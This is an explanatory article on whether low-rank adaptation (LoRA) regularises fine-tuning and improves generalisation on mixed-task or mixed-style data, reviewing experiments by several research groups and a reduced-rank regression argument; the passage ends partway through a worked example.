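# Whether low-rank adaptation acts as a regulariser that improves generalisation on heterogeneous data

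## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large neural network by leaving its pretrained weights unchanged and training a small correction to them, with a fixed limit on the correction's rank. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA* to save memory and storage. Some researchers have since argued that the limit also stops a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, so that LoRA can match or beat training all the weights, especially when the data mix many tasks, styles or domains.

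### Fine-tuning and overfitting

A language model consists mostly of matrices of numbers called weights. Pretraining adjusts these weights on a very large body of text to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next piece of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific set, such as several thousand instructions with good answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Hu and colleagues describe it as starting from the pretrained weights and following the gradient step by step, which produces a new model as large as the old one. For GPT-3, the largest model in their experiments, each task adds another 175 billion numbers.

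A model with billions of weights can lower its loss on a few thousand examples partly by memorising them, including their wrong answers and incidental wording. These gains do not carry over to new text. Researchers call this overfitting, and its usual sign is that the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples, which are not used in training, levels off or rises. The generalisation gap is the held-out loss minus the training loss. Regularisation is anything that makes a model fit its training data less closely so that it does better on new data. For example, weight decay pulls weights towards zero throughout training.

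### The low-rank update

For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA uses the matrix

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

in its place. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. Hu and colleagues filled A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero at the start, and fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model. (With zeros in both matrices neither would receive a gradient, and training could never begin.) The constant α sets the scale of the update, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes.

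Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 numbers in a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × 4096 numbers in A and as many in B, for a total of 131,072, or less than 0.8 per cent of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a user can add the update ΔW = (α/r)BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

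The number of trained values is separate from the rank limit, though people often conflate the two. At r = 2048, an adapter for this matrix has as many trained values as the matrix itself, but its update can reach only half the full rank. At r = 4096, it has twice as many, and the rank of the update is no longer restricted.

### Rank and singular values

A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Any matrix is a sum of steps, each of which takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and sends the result along one direction in the output. The rank is the number of steps with a nonzero singular value. A rank-16 update to the matrix above therefore changes the layer's response along at most 16 input directions, which are learned in training, and leaves the output unchanged for any input at right angles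 to all of them.

The rank limit applies only to the change in the weights. W′ usually still has full rank, as Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*. A rank-16 update can alter all 16.8 million entries, but not independently of one another. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) contrasts LoRA with sparsity penalties, which assume that many individual parameters are exactly zero.

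Singular values also show how much error a rank limit introduces. The best rank-r approximation of a matrix keeps the r largest singular values, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. If an ideal update had singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, its best rank-2 approximation would have a squared error of 1.25 out of a total of 126.25, or about 1 per cent. If all four values were equal, the error would be half the total. Both updates have rank 4, but the first has a lower effective rank, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread.

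LoRA began with the hypothesis that the update needed for fine-tuning resembles the first case. Aghajanyan and colleagues had found that pretrained language models still learn well when training is restricted to a small random subspace of their weights. Hu and colleagues inferred that the change in each weight matrix might have a low "intrinsic rank", and they tested the idea on GPT-3 with ranks from 1 to 64. When they adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer, accuracy on WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, was 73.4 per cent at rank 1 and 73.5 per cent at rank 64. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 91.3 and 91.4 per cent. They also compared the directions in adapters of rank 8 and rank 64. The strongest direction was largely the same in both, but the others were not, and they suspected that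 these were mostly noise.

These flat scores are good evidence that two particular tasks need few directions, but they are not evidence of regularisation. If the extra rank had caused overfitting, rank 64 should have scored worse than rank 1, and it did not. Each run also trained on only one task, so the scores don't show how rank affects performance on mixed data. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task, and their example of an exception was a task in a different language from the pretraining data. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still presents low intrinsic rank as the hypothesis behind the method, and adds that the low-rank structure often leaves performance below that of full fine-tuning on complex tasks.

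### Two meanings of implicit regularisation

Papers on LoRA often describe its supposed benefit as "implicit regularisation", and they use the phrase for two different mechanisms.

One form of regularisation is the rank limit itself. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) write LoRA as ordinary loss minimisation under the constraint rank(ΔW) ≤ r. The product form enforces this constraint, so training cannot produce an update of higher rank. The limit is implicit only in that no penalty is added to the loss.

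The stricter meaning comes from deep learning theory and concerns the choice among solutions that are all available to the model. When a model has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings may fit the data perfectly and so have the same training loss. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) attributes the choice among them to the optimisation algorithm. *Deep learning* (2021) describes this bias towards certain solutions as a by-product of the algorithm rather than a property that someone enforces.

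For example, a model with two weights and one training example might need to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs do, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Every gradient lies along the direction (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) stops at (1, 2), the solution nearest to the start. Balzano and colleagues derive the general version for linear regression, in which gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm, even though the loss does not penalise large norms.

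In the linear case, gradient descent from pretrained weights ends at the perfect fit closest to those weights, and this holds for full fine-tuning too. Full fine-tuning is therefore, strictly, a regularised method, although *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a study of how hidden preferences pass between models through training data, treats it as the unregularised baseline. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) contrasts the two mechanisms, explaining that LoRA places a hard restriction on rank, while full fine-tuning has surplus parameters that the optimiser's own bias can make harmless.

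Papers on LoRA use "implicit regularisation" in both senses. *Beyond Full Fine-tuning* (2024), a study of multi-task training by Xin, Lu and colleagues, attributes it to LoRA's "constrained learning capacity", meaning its rank limit. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails Loudly* (2025) uses the strict sense when it argues that zero initialisation and weight decay steer training towards small, low-rank updates. So does *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024), which finds that training settles on a lower rank than in ordinary LoRA when the update is a product of more matrices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the term broadly, as any preference over solutions that arises from the algorithm, the starting point, the parameterisation or the training path. It warns that the term does not imply good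 generalisation.

Experiments can partly separate the two mechanisms. If the rank limit causes the benefit, the benefit should shrink as r rises and vanish once r equals the full dimension of the matrix. If the benefit comes from how gradient descent behaves on a product of two matrices, some of it could survive at full rank, where the limit no longer rules out any updates.

### Varied data and three kinds of generalisation

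Heterogeneous data are training data that mix groups of examples with different patterns. The groups may be tasks, such as translation and summarisation. *Exploring Training on Heterogeneous Data with Mixture of Low-rank Adapters* (2024) uses the term in a multi-task setting. The groups may also be styles. In *BQ-LoRA*, Park and Lee (2026) combined 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and OpenHermes-2.5, two instruction datasets written in different styles. Groups can also be domains, such as law and medicine, or users with different habits and preferences. Results for one kind of heterogeneity may not hold for another. For example, two tasks can draw on the same skill, but two users may want opposite answers to the same question, and a single update can satisfy both users only if the input shows who is asking.

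More varied data could plausibly make the low-rank restriction either more or less helpful. If the number of examples is fixed, more groups means fewer examples of each, which gives an unrestricted model more chances to fit each group's quirks. An adapter with few directions might have to use them for what the groups share. But varied data can also contain more that is worth learning, and 16 directions may be too few to learn it.

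"Generalisation" has three meanings in this debate. Suppose that someone fine-tunes a model to classify film reviews and to summarise news.

- Performance on seen tasks is how well the model classifies new reviews and summarises new articles.
- Performance on unseen tasks is how well it does something absent from the fine-tuning data, such as answering questions about a contract.
- Retention is how much it keeps of what it could do before, for instance translation. The loss of such abilities is called forgetting.

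Strong retention alone cannot show that LoRA generalises better from its training data, because an adapter that stayed at zero would retain everything and learn nothing. Many benchmark averages combine retention and learning in one score. When Park and Lee fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on Alpaca with ordinary 16-bit adapters, its score on IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following, fell from 54.3 to 43.3. An average that includes IFEval combines this loss with whatever the model learned.

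### A test for regularisation

Testing whether LoRA regularises requires comparing its training loss and held-out loss with those of full fine-tuning on the same data. The held-out examples must come from the same mixture as the training examples.

| LoRA's training loss | LoRA's held-out loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Equal or lower | Regularisation |
| Higher | Higher | Underfitting |
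| Lower | Lower | Better optimisation |
| Lower | Higher | More overfitting than full fine-tuning |

The generalisation gap cannot replace the training and held-out losses. If full fine-tuning reaches a training loss of 1.00 and a held-out loss of 1.30, and LoRA reaches 1.25 and 1.35, LoRA has the smaller gap but is the worse model. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) measured the gap for Llama-3-8B at ranks 4, 16, 64 and 256 and typically found the smallest at rank 16. This suggests that limiting the rank can narrow the gap, although the gap does not always shrink as the rank falls, or it would have been smallest at rank 4.

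A higher training loss can also come from too low a learning rate or too few steps, and stopping early can itself reduce overfitting. This is a real risk with LoRA, which He and colleagues found to be more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings. A fair comparison requires tuning each method separately.

If the claim about heterogeneous data is true, LoRA's advantage should also grow as the data become more varied, with the number of examples and the training budget fixed. The advantage here is the held-out loss of full fine-tuning minus that of LoRA. A win for LoRA on one mixed dataset does not establish this growth, since LoRA might win by just as much on uniform data.

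Park and Lee state nearly the same test, but their main experiment falls short of it. They compared ordinary LoRA adapters with adapters that store each number as a single bit. On Alpaca, the one-bit adapters had a higher final training loss (about 1.18, against 1.02) but a better test perplexity (9.86, against 10.39), a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Park and Lee interpret this as a sign of regularisation. However, the test text was WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles, rather than held-out Alpaca examples, and the model had scored 9.80 before any fine-tuning. The perplexity figures therefore measure how well the model retained its existing ability. Both kinds of adapter also had rank 16, so the experiment tested the effect of the adapter's precision, not of its rank limit.

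## Direct tests on many-task and mixed-style data

Two papers test most directly whether varied training data favour LoRA. Xin and colleagues varied the number of training tasks from 100 to 756, and Park and Lee compared data in one style with a mixture of two. Both papers report wins for the more restricted method and attribute them to regularisation. To support the claim about heterogeneous data, however, the wins must also grow as the data become more varied. They mostly shrink in Xin and colleagues' results, and in Park and Lee's the growth depends on a single test score.

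### Scores by rank and number of tasks

Xin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a benchmark of 1,616 language tasks with expert-written instructions. The tasks range from classification and information extraction to rewriting text, so the data varies mainly in what the model has to do. The four training sets held 100, 250, 500 and 756 tasks, with 100 examples per task, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. The team applied LoRA at eleven ranks, from 4 to 4096, to the four attention matrices in each layer, which control how the model combines information from different words.

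They scored every model on new examples from the 100 tasks in the smallest training set, which all the models had seen, and separately on examples from 119 tasks that none of them had seen. They repeated the procedure with three samples of training tasks and averaged the results. The scores below are Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of an answer's wording matches the reference answer in the same order.

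| Test | Method | 100 tasks | 250 tasks | 500 tasks | 756 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | LoRA, rank 4 | 43.59 | 45.43 | 47.45 | 47.63 |
| Seen | LoRA, rank 16 | 49.75 | 51.53 | 52.86 | 53.77 |
| Seen | LoRA, rank 128 | 56.60 | 58.33 | 60.07 | 61.21 |
| Seen | LoRA, rank 512 | 61.19 | 62.81 | 63.75 | 64.52 |
| Seen | LoRA, rank 1024 | 62.79 | 63.59 | 64.94 | 65.42 |
| Seen | LoRA, rank 4096 | 64.74 | 65.50 | 66.60 | 66.87 |
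| Seen | Full fine-tuning | 64.70 | 65.02 | 65.68 | 66.22 |
| Unseen | LoRA, rank 4 | 39.25 | 40.07 | 41.14 | 42.22 |
| Unseen | LoRA, rank 16 | 39.84 | 40.85 | 42.51 | 42.46 |
| Unseen | LoRA, rank 128 | 41.33 | 42.68 | 43.48 | 44.41 |
| Unseen | LoRA, rank 512 | 42.09 | 43.20 | 45.15 | 45.53 |
| Unseen | LoRA, rank 1024 | 42.55 | 44.19 | 45.66 | 46.96 |
| Unseen | LoRA, rank 4096 | 42.64 | 44.14 | 46.97 | 48.36 |
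| Unseen | Full fine-tuning | 37.77 | 42.21 | 45.12 | 46.71 |

On unseen tasks, LoRA at rank 4096 beat full fine-tuning with every training set, while low ranks did so only when there were few tasks. The smallest rank at which LoRA beat full fine-tuning was 4 with 100 tasks, 128 with 250, 512 with 500 and 1024 with all 756. By exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, the corresponding ranks were 8, 1024, 2048 and 2048. This threshold generally rose as tasks were added, but it should have fallen or at least stayed the same if variety made a tight limit on rank more useful.

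LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning also shrank as the number of tasks grew. At rank 4096, it fell from 4.9 points with 100 tasks to 1.7 with 756. Rank 16, a common choice in practice, went from 2.1 points ahead to more than 4 points behind.

On seen tasks, the highest rank roughly matched full fine-tuning, going from level with it to 0.7 points ahead as the number of tasks grew. In exact match, however, it trailed full fine-tuning on three of the four training sets. Low ranks did far worse on seen tasks. With 100 training tasks, rank 4 scored 21 points below full fine-tuning on seen tasks but 1.5 points above it on unseen ones.

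### The same comparison with the amount of data fixed

Each task added 100 examples, so training sets with more tasks also had more data and more training steps. Xin and colleagues removed this problem in a second experiment by keeping the total at 25,000 examples and drawing 250 from each of 100 tasks, 100 from each of 250, or 50 from each of 500. Task variety therefore rose while the amount of data and training stayed the same, as a test of the claim requires. The table gives LoRA's Rouge-L score minus that of full fine-tuning.

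| Test and rank | 100 tasks | 250 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, rank 16 | −12.4 | −13.5 | −15.4 |
| Seen, rank 2048 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Unseen, rank 16 | +4.3 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Unseen, rank 2048 | +7.8 | +2.4 | +0.5 |

LoRA's relative performance worsened as the data became more varied in all four rows. At 500 tasks, rank 2048 no longer led on unseen tasks by exact match (28.4 against 28.5). The small improvement on seen tasks in the main experiment reversed once the amounts of data and training were fixed, so it probably came from the extra data or the extra training.

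The two experiments together also provide the best evidence for Xin and colleagues' explanation. When they kept the same 100 tasks but raised the number of examples per task from 100 to 250, full fine-tuning's score rose from 64.7 to 68.1 on seen tasks but fell from 37.8 to 35.8 on unseen tasks. LoRA at rank 2048 improved on both. It looks as though full fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks specialised the model in them at the expense of others, and that LoRA avoided this.

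However, the harm was greatest where the data were least varied. With 500 tasks and the same 25,000 examples, full fine-tuning scored 44.7 on unseen tasks, almost 9 points more than with 100 tasks. This is probably because learning patterns specific to one task helps less when training covers hundreds of tasks, so variety itself discourages overfitting to particular tasks. If so, variety can partly substitute for restricting the update, and LoRA's protection matters less when the training data are very mixed.

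### The part played by the rank limit

LLaMA-7B's attention matrices are 4096 by 4096, so an adapter of rank 4096 has no rank limit. That rank gave the best Rouge-L score on unseen tasks with three of the four training sets. With the other set, which had 250 tasks, it came third, less than half a point behind rank 2048 and only slightly behind rank 1024. Lowering the rank nearly always lowered the score. The rank-4096 adapter also beat full fine-tuning on unseen tasks with every training set, so LoRA's wins on those tasks cannot depend on the rank limit.

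The wins must come from something else that differed between the methods, and a good deal did:

- LoRA changed only the attention matrices and left about two-thirds of the model's weights frozen, while full fine-tuning changed everything.
- LoRA used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a linear schedule, and full fine-tuning used 3 × 10⁻⁵ with a cosine schedule. Xin and colleagues did not search for the best rate for either.
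- The adapters had 5 per cent dropout, which randomly switches off some of their inputs during training and is a regulariser in its own right.
- Every model trained for six passes through the data. If full fine-tuning had begun to overfit after two or three, this would have counted against it.

The product form of the update could also have helped through the stricter kind of implicit regularisation, which acts through the optimiser. Xin and colleagues published test scores but no training losses, so we cannot use their results to distinguish these possibilities.

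In a smaller experiment, reported in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of school maths problems (45 per cent), Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. LoRA and direct training both changed the same single matrix in each layer, and the adapters had rank 896, the highest that this matrix allows. LoRA reached a lower perplexity than direct training on the training mixture (4.77 against 5.64) but a higher one on held-out maths problems (1.93 against 1.82). This suggests that LoRA overfitted more on maths, although there was only one run of direct training, so the difference could be partly chance. The result gives no sign that writing an update as a product of two matrices protects against overfitting on mixed data.

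### Correct form and correct answers

Some of LoRA's success on unseen tasks also comes from the form of its answers more than their content. In one task that Xin and colleagues describe, the model must choose between "Response 1" and "Response 2". The fully fine-tuned model often answered "yes", "no" or simply "1", all of which score zero under exact match. With LoRA, the model used the required form even at rank 16, but often picked the wrong option.

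At low ranks, LoRA tended to give the same option regardless of the input. Its scores rose noticeably only above rank 128 on classification tasks that involved judging whether one text follows from another or telling causes from effects, and only at a rank of about 512 on the task with the two responses. Xin and colleagues conclude that LoRA's high scores on unseen tasks may largely reflect correct formatting, and they say that full fine-tuning's misformatted answers are not evidence of overfitting.

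So with 100 training tasks, a rank-4 adapter could beat full fine-tuning by answering with one of the listed options, without having learned which one to choose. Following the requested format on a new task is a useful form of generalisation, and full fine-tuning was worse at it. But it is a much narrower skill than solving the task, and a score that combines the two can favour a model that solves fewer problems.

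### A second study on the same benchmark

*Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (He, 2024) used the same benchmark and also tested on 119 unseen tasks, but searched five learning rates for each method. It trained T5-3B on 707 tasks with 100 examples each and used 50 separate tasks for validation. On unseen tasks, full fine-tuning scored 47.8 and the best LoRA run scored 47.1, at rank 512, the highest rank in the search. The gap was wider on new examples of seen tasks, where full fine-tuning scored 59.7 and LoRA scored 55.4.

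The two studies disagree about small numbers of tasks. Xin and colleagues found LoRA's largest lead when tasks were few, while in He's runs LoRA needed more training tasks than full fine-tuning before it began to generalise to new ones. LoRA's results in He's runs also varied more from run to run when tasks were few. The studies used different models and learning rates, and adapted different matrices. In He's runs, LoRA adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer, which probably held it back on seen tasks. Because LoRA's lead disappeared under these changes, it is hard to attribute to low-rank adaptation in general.

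The studies agree that higher ranks help on many-task data. Some of the apparent benefit may come from the learning rate, since in He's search rank 8 scored 42.3 at the rate Xin and colleagues used and 44.8 at its best rate. But the largest adapter still scored highest when each rank was run at its best rate.

He also ran a direct test on highly mixed data by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on TÜLU, a collection of instruction datasets written by people and language models. Its sources and styles vary as well as its tasks. LoRA at rank 512 averaged 38.8 over five tests, compared with 43.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA was half a point ahead on factual questions, but 8 points behind on school maths and 14 behind on writing code. The size of the gap is uncertain because he did not search for the best learning rate and the adapters again changed only two attention matrices.

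### Training on tasks separately and together

Another way to test the claim is to train on several tasks separately and then together. In *One Model, Many Skills*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) did this using four models with 125 million to 1.5 billion weights and four tasks about computer code: recognising functions that do the same thing, finding security flaws, predicting which software tests give inconsistent results, and finding code that matches a description. LoRA had rank 16 and adapted the attention matrices. They scored the models on new examples of the same tasks.

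Over the 16 combinations of model and task, LoRA scored an average of 1.4 points higher than full fine-tuning when each task had its own model. When one model was trained on all four tasks, LoRA scored an average of 0.5 points lower. Mixing the tasks appears to have removed LoRA's advantage.

Much of the change comes from code search, however. When trained on that task alone, two of the models scored 10 and 16 points higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. These gaps may be due more to the full fine-tuning runs than to LoRA, because in both models full fine-tuning did better at code search after training on the mixture than after training on code search alone. Excluding code search, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.8 points when trained on each task separately and by 1.2 points when trained on the mixture. With one random seed and fixed learning rates, this 0.4-point shift is too small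 to count as evidence that mixing hurts LoRA, and it does not show that mixing helps.

### One-bit adapters and the argument from norm control

Park and Lee tested a different restriction. Their baseline was QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each and trains ordinary 16-bit LoRA adapters on top. In BQ-LoRA, their own one-bit method, both adapter matrices contain only +1 and −1, and the update is

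ΔW = sγB̃Ã, with γ = α/√(r·k)

where B̃ and Ã are the matrices of signs, k is the number of columns of W, and s is a single trained number for each adapted matrix. Since s starts at zero, fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model, as in ordinary LoRA. During training, an ordinary number stands behind each sign, and the sign flips when this number crosses zero.

The argument for regularisation rests on the singular values of the update. The rows of a large random sign matrix are almost at right angles, so the r singular values of B̃Ã are nearly equal. After training, the largest singular values of the 960 sign matrices that Park and Lee examined were still within 5 per cent of those of random ones. A one-bit adapter therefore spreads its update evenly over its directions, and s alone sets the update's size. An ordinary adapter can put most of its update into one direction. On Qwen2.5-7B,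 the strongest direction held 53 per cent of the squared size of the update in ordinary adapters and 8 per cent in one-bit adapters.

Park and Lee connect this to overfitting through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For a single linear layer, n training examples and inputs of length at most R, they show that it is at most

ρR/√n

where ρ is the largest singular value that any update in the class can have. A smaller ρ guarantees a smaller generalisation gap. For one-bit adapters with typical signs, ρ is at most of the order of s·α·√(d/r), where d is the number of rows of W and s takes its largest value. Ordinary LoRA has no such bound, since its matrices can grow without limit.

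Rank is in the denominator of this formula, so at fixed s and α, a higher rank lowers the bound by spreading the same total change over more directions. The argument therefore supports small, even updates but gives no reason to prefer a low rank.

The contrast with ordinary LoRA also has a gap. Nothing in the one-bit design limits s, so Park and Lee insert the largest value they observe after training, but one could just as well measure the largest singular value of an ordinary adapter after training. In a rough comparison based on their averages, the one-bit design kept the largest singular value lower on only one of the two models. As a fraction of the pretrained matrix's Frobenius norm (its overall size), the value was about 0.046 for one-bit adapters and 0.056 for ordinary ones on Qwen2.5-7B, and about 0.058 and 0.045 respectively on LLaMA-2-7B.

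### One style against two

Park and Lee predicted that one-bit adapters would gain more from mixed data, because an ordinary adapter has more opportunity to overfit each style. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca, OpenHermes-2.5, and a half-and-half mixture of the two, for 3,000 steps each. Five tests were common to all three datasets, covering general knowledge, science questions, everyday plausibility, resistance to common misconceptions, and school maths problems (GSM8K). The one-bit adapters led by an average of about 0.5 points on OpenHermes and 3.5 points on the mixture, which Park and Lee present as confirmation of their prediction.

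Almost all of the difference comes from GSM8K. The table shows how far NormScale, one of the two versions of the one-bit adapter, leads with and without that test.

| Training data | Lead on five tests | Lead without GSM8K | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.67 | 1.40 | 2 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Mixture | 3.49 | 0.79 | 1 |

Without the maths score, the lead on the mixture is the same as on OpenHermes and smaller than on Alpaca. The other version, LearnThresh, also has similar leads on OpenHermes (1.02 points) and the mixture (1.08). Mixing the styles therefore made no visible difference on four of the five tests.

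Ordinary adapters scored oddly low on GSM8K after training on the mixture, at 60.2, compared with 67.7 after Alpaca and 70.7 after OpenHermes. The mixture's two conflicting styles might have damaged the model's maths. Park and Lee graded GSM8K by strict matching, so a change in how the model wrote its final answers could also have lowered the score without any loss of arithmetic. The low score may also be due to chance, since they trained on the mixture with only one seed. Elsewhere in the paper, a one-bit adapter scores 61.4 on the same test, which Park and Lee call a likely single-seed outlier. The ordinary adapter's 60.2 may be one too, and it should be treated with the same suspicion until someone repeats the run.

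Even a reliable difference would not show whether LoRA outperforms full fine-tuning, because Park and Lee only compared one kind of adapter with another. The five tests also measure abilities that the model largely had before fine-tuning, so higher scores may reflect better retention, as with the perplexity on encyclopedia text.

### Other explanations for the one-bit results

One-bit adapters had higher training loss on every model for which Park and Lee published loss curves, but they did not always have better test scores. On LLaMA-2-7B, the two one-bit versions averaged 41.8 and 41.7 over six tests, against 42.6 for QLoRA and 43.2 for LoftQ, another method with 16-bit adapters. They did better at maths and much worse on resistance to misconceptions. Without the misconceptions test, they beat QLoRA by 0.7 to 0.8 points but still trailed LoftQ slightly. On LLaMA-2-70B, with one seed, QLoRA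 had the best average with or without that test. A higher training loss together with a lower test average looks more like underfitting than regularisation.

Park and Lee suggest that LLaMA-2 needs to learn more new behaviour because it had much less pretraining than Qwen2.5, and that ordinary adapters learn this behaviour more easily. The difference may also be related to singular values, since one-bit adapters led on the model where their largest singular value was smaller than QLoRA's and did relatively worse on the model where it was larger. With only two model families, neither explanation has been tested much.

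Training time accounts for part of the difference on Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 steps on Alpaca, less than one pass through the data, ordinary adapters had a perplexity of 9.74 on encyclopedia text, better than one-bit adapters had after 3,000 steps. Ordinary adapters also averaged about a point higher on the five tests after 1,000 steps than after 3,000, although one-bit adapters still led by 1.1 points at the earlier stage. Stopping early would have given ordinary adapters some of the benefit that Park and Lee attribute to precision. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which may not suit both. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a comparison of ten LoRA methods, found one that needed a rate more than ten times lower than ordinary LoRA's.

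Rank had little effect on the average score across the five tests. Ordinary adapters trained on Alpaca averaged 68.0 at rank 8 and 68.1 at rank 32. Perplexity on encyclopedia text was worse at rank 32 (11.9) than at rank 8 (10.5), so a lower rank may have helped preserve the model's general language ability.

Evenly spread updates may matter more for preserving abilities than a poor fit to the training data. Sawada and Goyal added a loss term that rewards ordinary adapters for spreading their updates evenly. With training on their three-domain mixture, this lowered perplexity on encyclopedia text from 19.6 to 14.7 and on the training mixture from 4.77 to 4.53. The term thus reduced forgetting and improved the fit to the training data, whereas regularisation normally worsens that fit. One-bit adapters may preserve abilities for the same reason, and their higher training loss could be a side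 effect. However, Sawada and Goyal did not hold the size of the updates fixed, so their result does not separate the effect of evenness from that of norm control.

### A cleaner test

The studies by Xin et al. and by Park and Lee both support the conclusion that some restrictions on fine-tuning can improve scores on tests that the training data do not cover. Neither study shows that low rank is the useful restriction, or that varied data increase the benefit.

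An experiment could test this by starting from the 25,000-example design of Xin and colleagues and dividing a fixed number of examples among, say, 1, 10, 100 and 500 tasks. For each number of tasks, it would compare low-rank adaptation at several ranks, up to the full dimension, with direct training of the same matrices. This would separate the effect of limiting the rank from the effect of writing the update as a product of two matrices.

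Besides training and held-out loss, the experiment would measure performance on unseen tasks, with separate scores for format and content. If variety makes a rank limit more useful, the rank with the lowest held-out loss should fall as the number of tasks rises, or at least the lead of low ranks over full rank should grow. The number of tasks is only one measure of variety, so the experiment should also compare tasks that share skills with tasks that conflict. Testing four levels of variety, six ranks plus direct training, five learning rates and three seeds would take 420 training runs, which is a lot for a 7-billion-weight model but much more manageable for one the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

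## Why a rank limit can reduce estimation error

Experiments so far give little sign that low rank itself improves generalisation, but statistical theory gives a reason to expect this under some conditions. Full fine-tuning estimates a very large number of values, and each estimate picks up some of the noise in the training data. If the update a task needs has low rank, a rank limit can remove most of this noise and keep the useful change. The argument is exact in one simple setting, where fine-tuning changes only the last layer of a network.

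### Fine-tuning the last layer as regression

Terry Ma (2026), in *LoRA Fine-Tuning as Reduced-Rank Regression in Frozen-Feature Models*, works out this case. A pretrained network turns each input x into a list of p numbers, φ(x), called features. The last layer, or head, is a matrix that turns the features into q outputs. Fine-tuning leaves the features as they are, changes the head, and uses squared error as its loss. The correct outputs for the new task follow

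y = (C₀ + Δ*)ᵀφ(x) + ε

where C₀ is the pretrained head, written with p rows and q columns, and Δ* is the change that the new task calls for. The last term, ε, is random noise with variance σ² in each output. It stands for whatever the features cannot predict, such as inconsistent labels.

With n training examples, let X hold their features (one example per row) and Y their correct outputs. Subtracting the pretrained head's predictions leaves the residuals, Ỹ = Y − XC₀, which are the pretrained model's errors on the new data. Fine-tuning then amounts to predicting these errors from the features. Full fine-tuning of the head does this by ordinary least squares, which has the solution

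Δ̂_full = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀỸ

provided that there are more examples than features. LoRA minimises the same squared error, but only over matrices of rank at most r. Statisticians have studied this problem since at least 1975 under the name reduced-rank regression, and it too has an exact solution:

Δ̂_LoRA = Δ̂_full V_r V_rᵀ

In this setting, the best low-rank update is the full update with its weaker output directions removed. The columns of V_r are the r output directions in which the full solution's predictions for the training examples, XΔ̂_full, have the largest singular values. Multiplying the full solution by V_r V_rᵀ keeps the part that lies along these directions and discards the rest.

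### What the limit saves and what it costs

Terry Ma measures error as the sum of squared differences between the entries of the estimated update and those of Δ*. If the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, this sum equals the average extra squared error on new examples, summed over the outputs. It therefore measures performance only on seen tasks.

For full fine-tuning of the head, the expected error is exactly σ²q·tr((XᵀX)⁻¹). When no combination of features is much weaker than the others, this is of order σ²pq/n, because there are pq values to estimate and each has a variance of about σ²/n. For LoRA, Terry Ma proves that the expected error is at most

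c(d²ᵣ₊₁ + d²ᵣ₊₂ + …) + Cσ²r(p + q)/n

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the singular values of Δ* in descending order.

The first term, the bias, is the sum of the squared singular values that a rank-r update must leave out, and more data cannot reduce it. The second term, the estimation error, grows with the number of entries in the two adapter matrices, r(p + q), and shrinks as examples are added. The constants c and C depend on how evenly the features vary in different directions. Statisticians call this an oracle bound because it compares the estimate with the best rank-r approximation of Δ*, which nobody could compute without knowing Δ*.

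An upper bound with unspecified constants cannot show that LoRA beats full fine-tuning. A second theorem does so for the case where Δ* has rank exactly r and n is very large compared with p and q. For uncorrelated features with unit variance, LoRA's error then approaches

σ²r(p + q − r)/n

which is always less than σ²pq/n when r is below both p and q. The count is r(p + q − r) rather than r(p + q) because many pairs of adapter matrices have the same product. One can mix the r directions in one matrix and undo the mixing in the other, which makes r² of the values redundant.

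### A worked example

Suppose the head has p = 100 features and q = 50 outputs, there are n = 300 examples, the noise variance is 0.25, and Δ* has rank 5. Full fine-tuning estimates 100 × 50 = 5,000 values, so its estimation error is about 0.25 × 5,000/300 ≈ 4.2. A rank-5 update has 5 × (100 + 50 − 5) = 725 free values, so its estimation error is about 0.25 × 725/300 ≈ 0.6, about a seventh as much. Whatever the method, the noise in a new example adds another 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 to the squared error.

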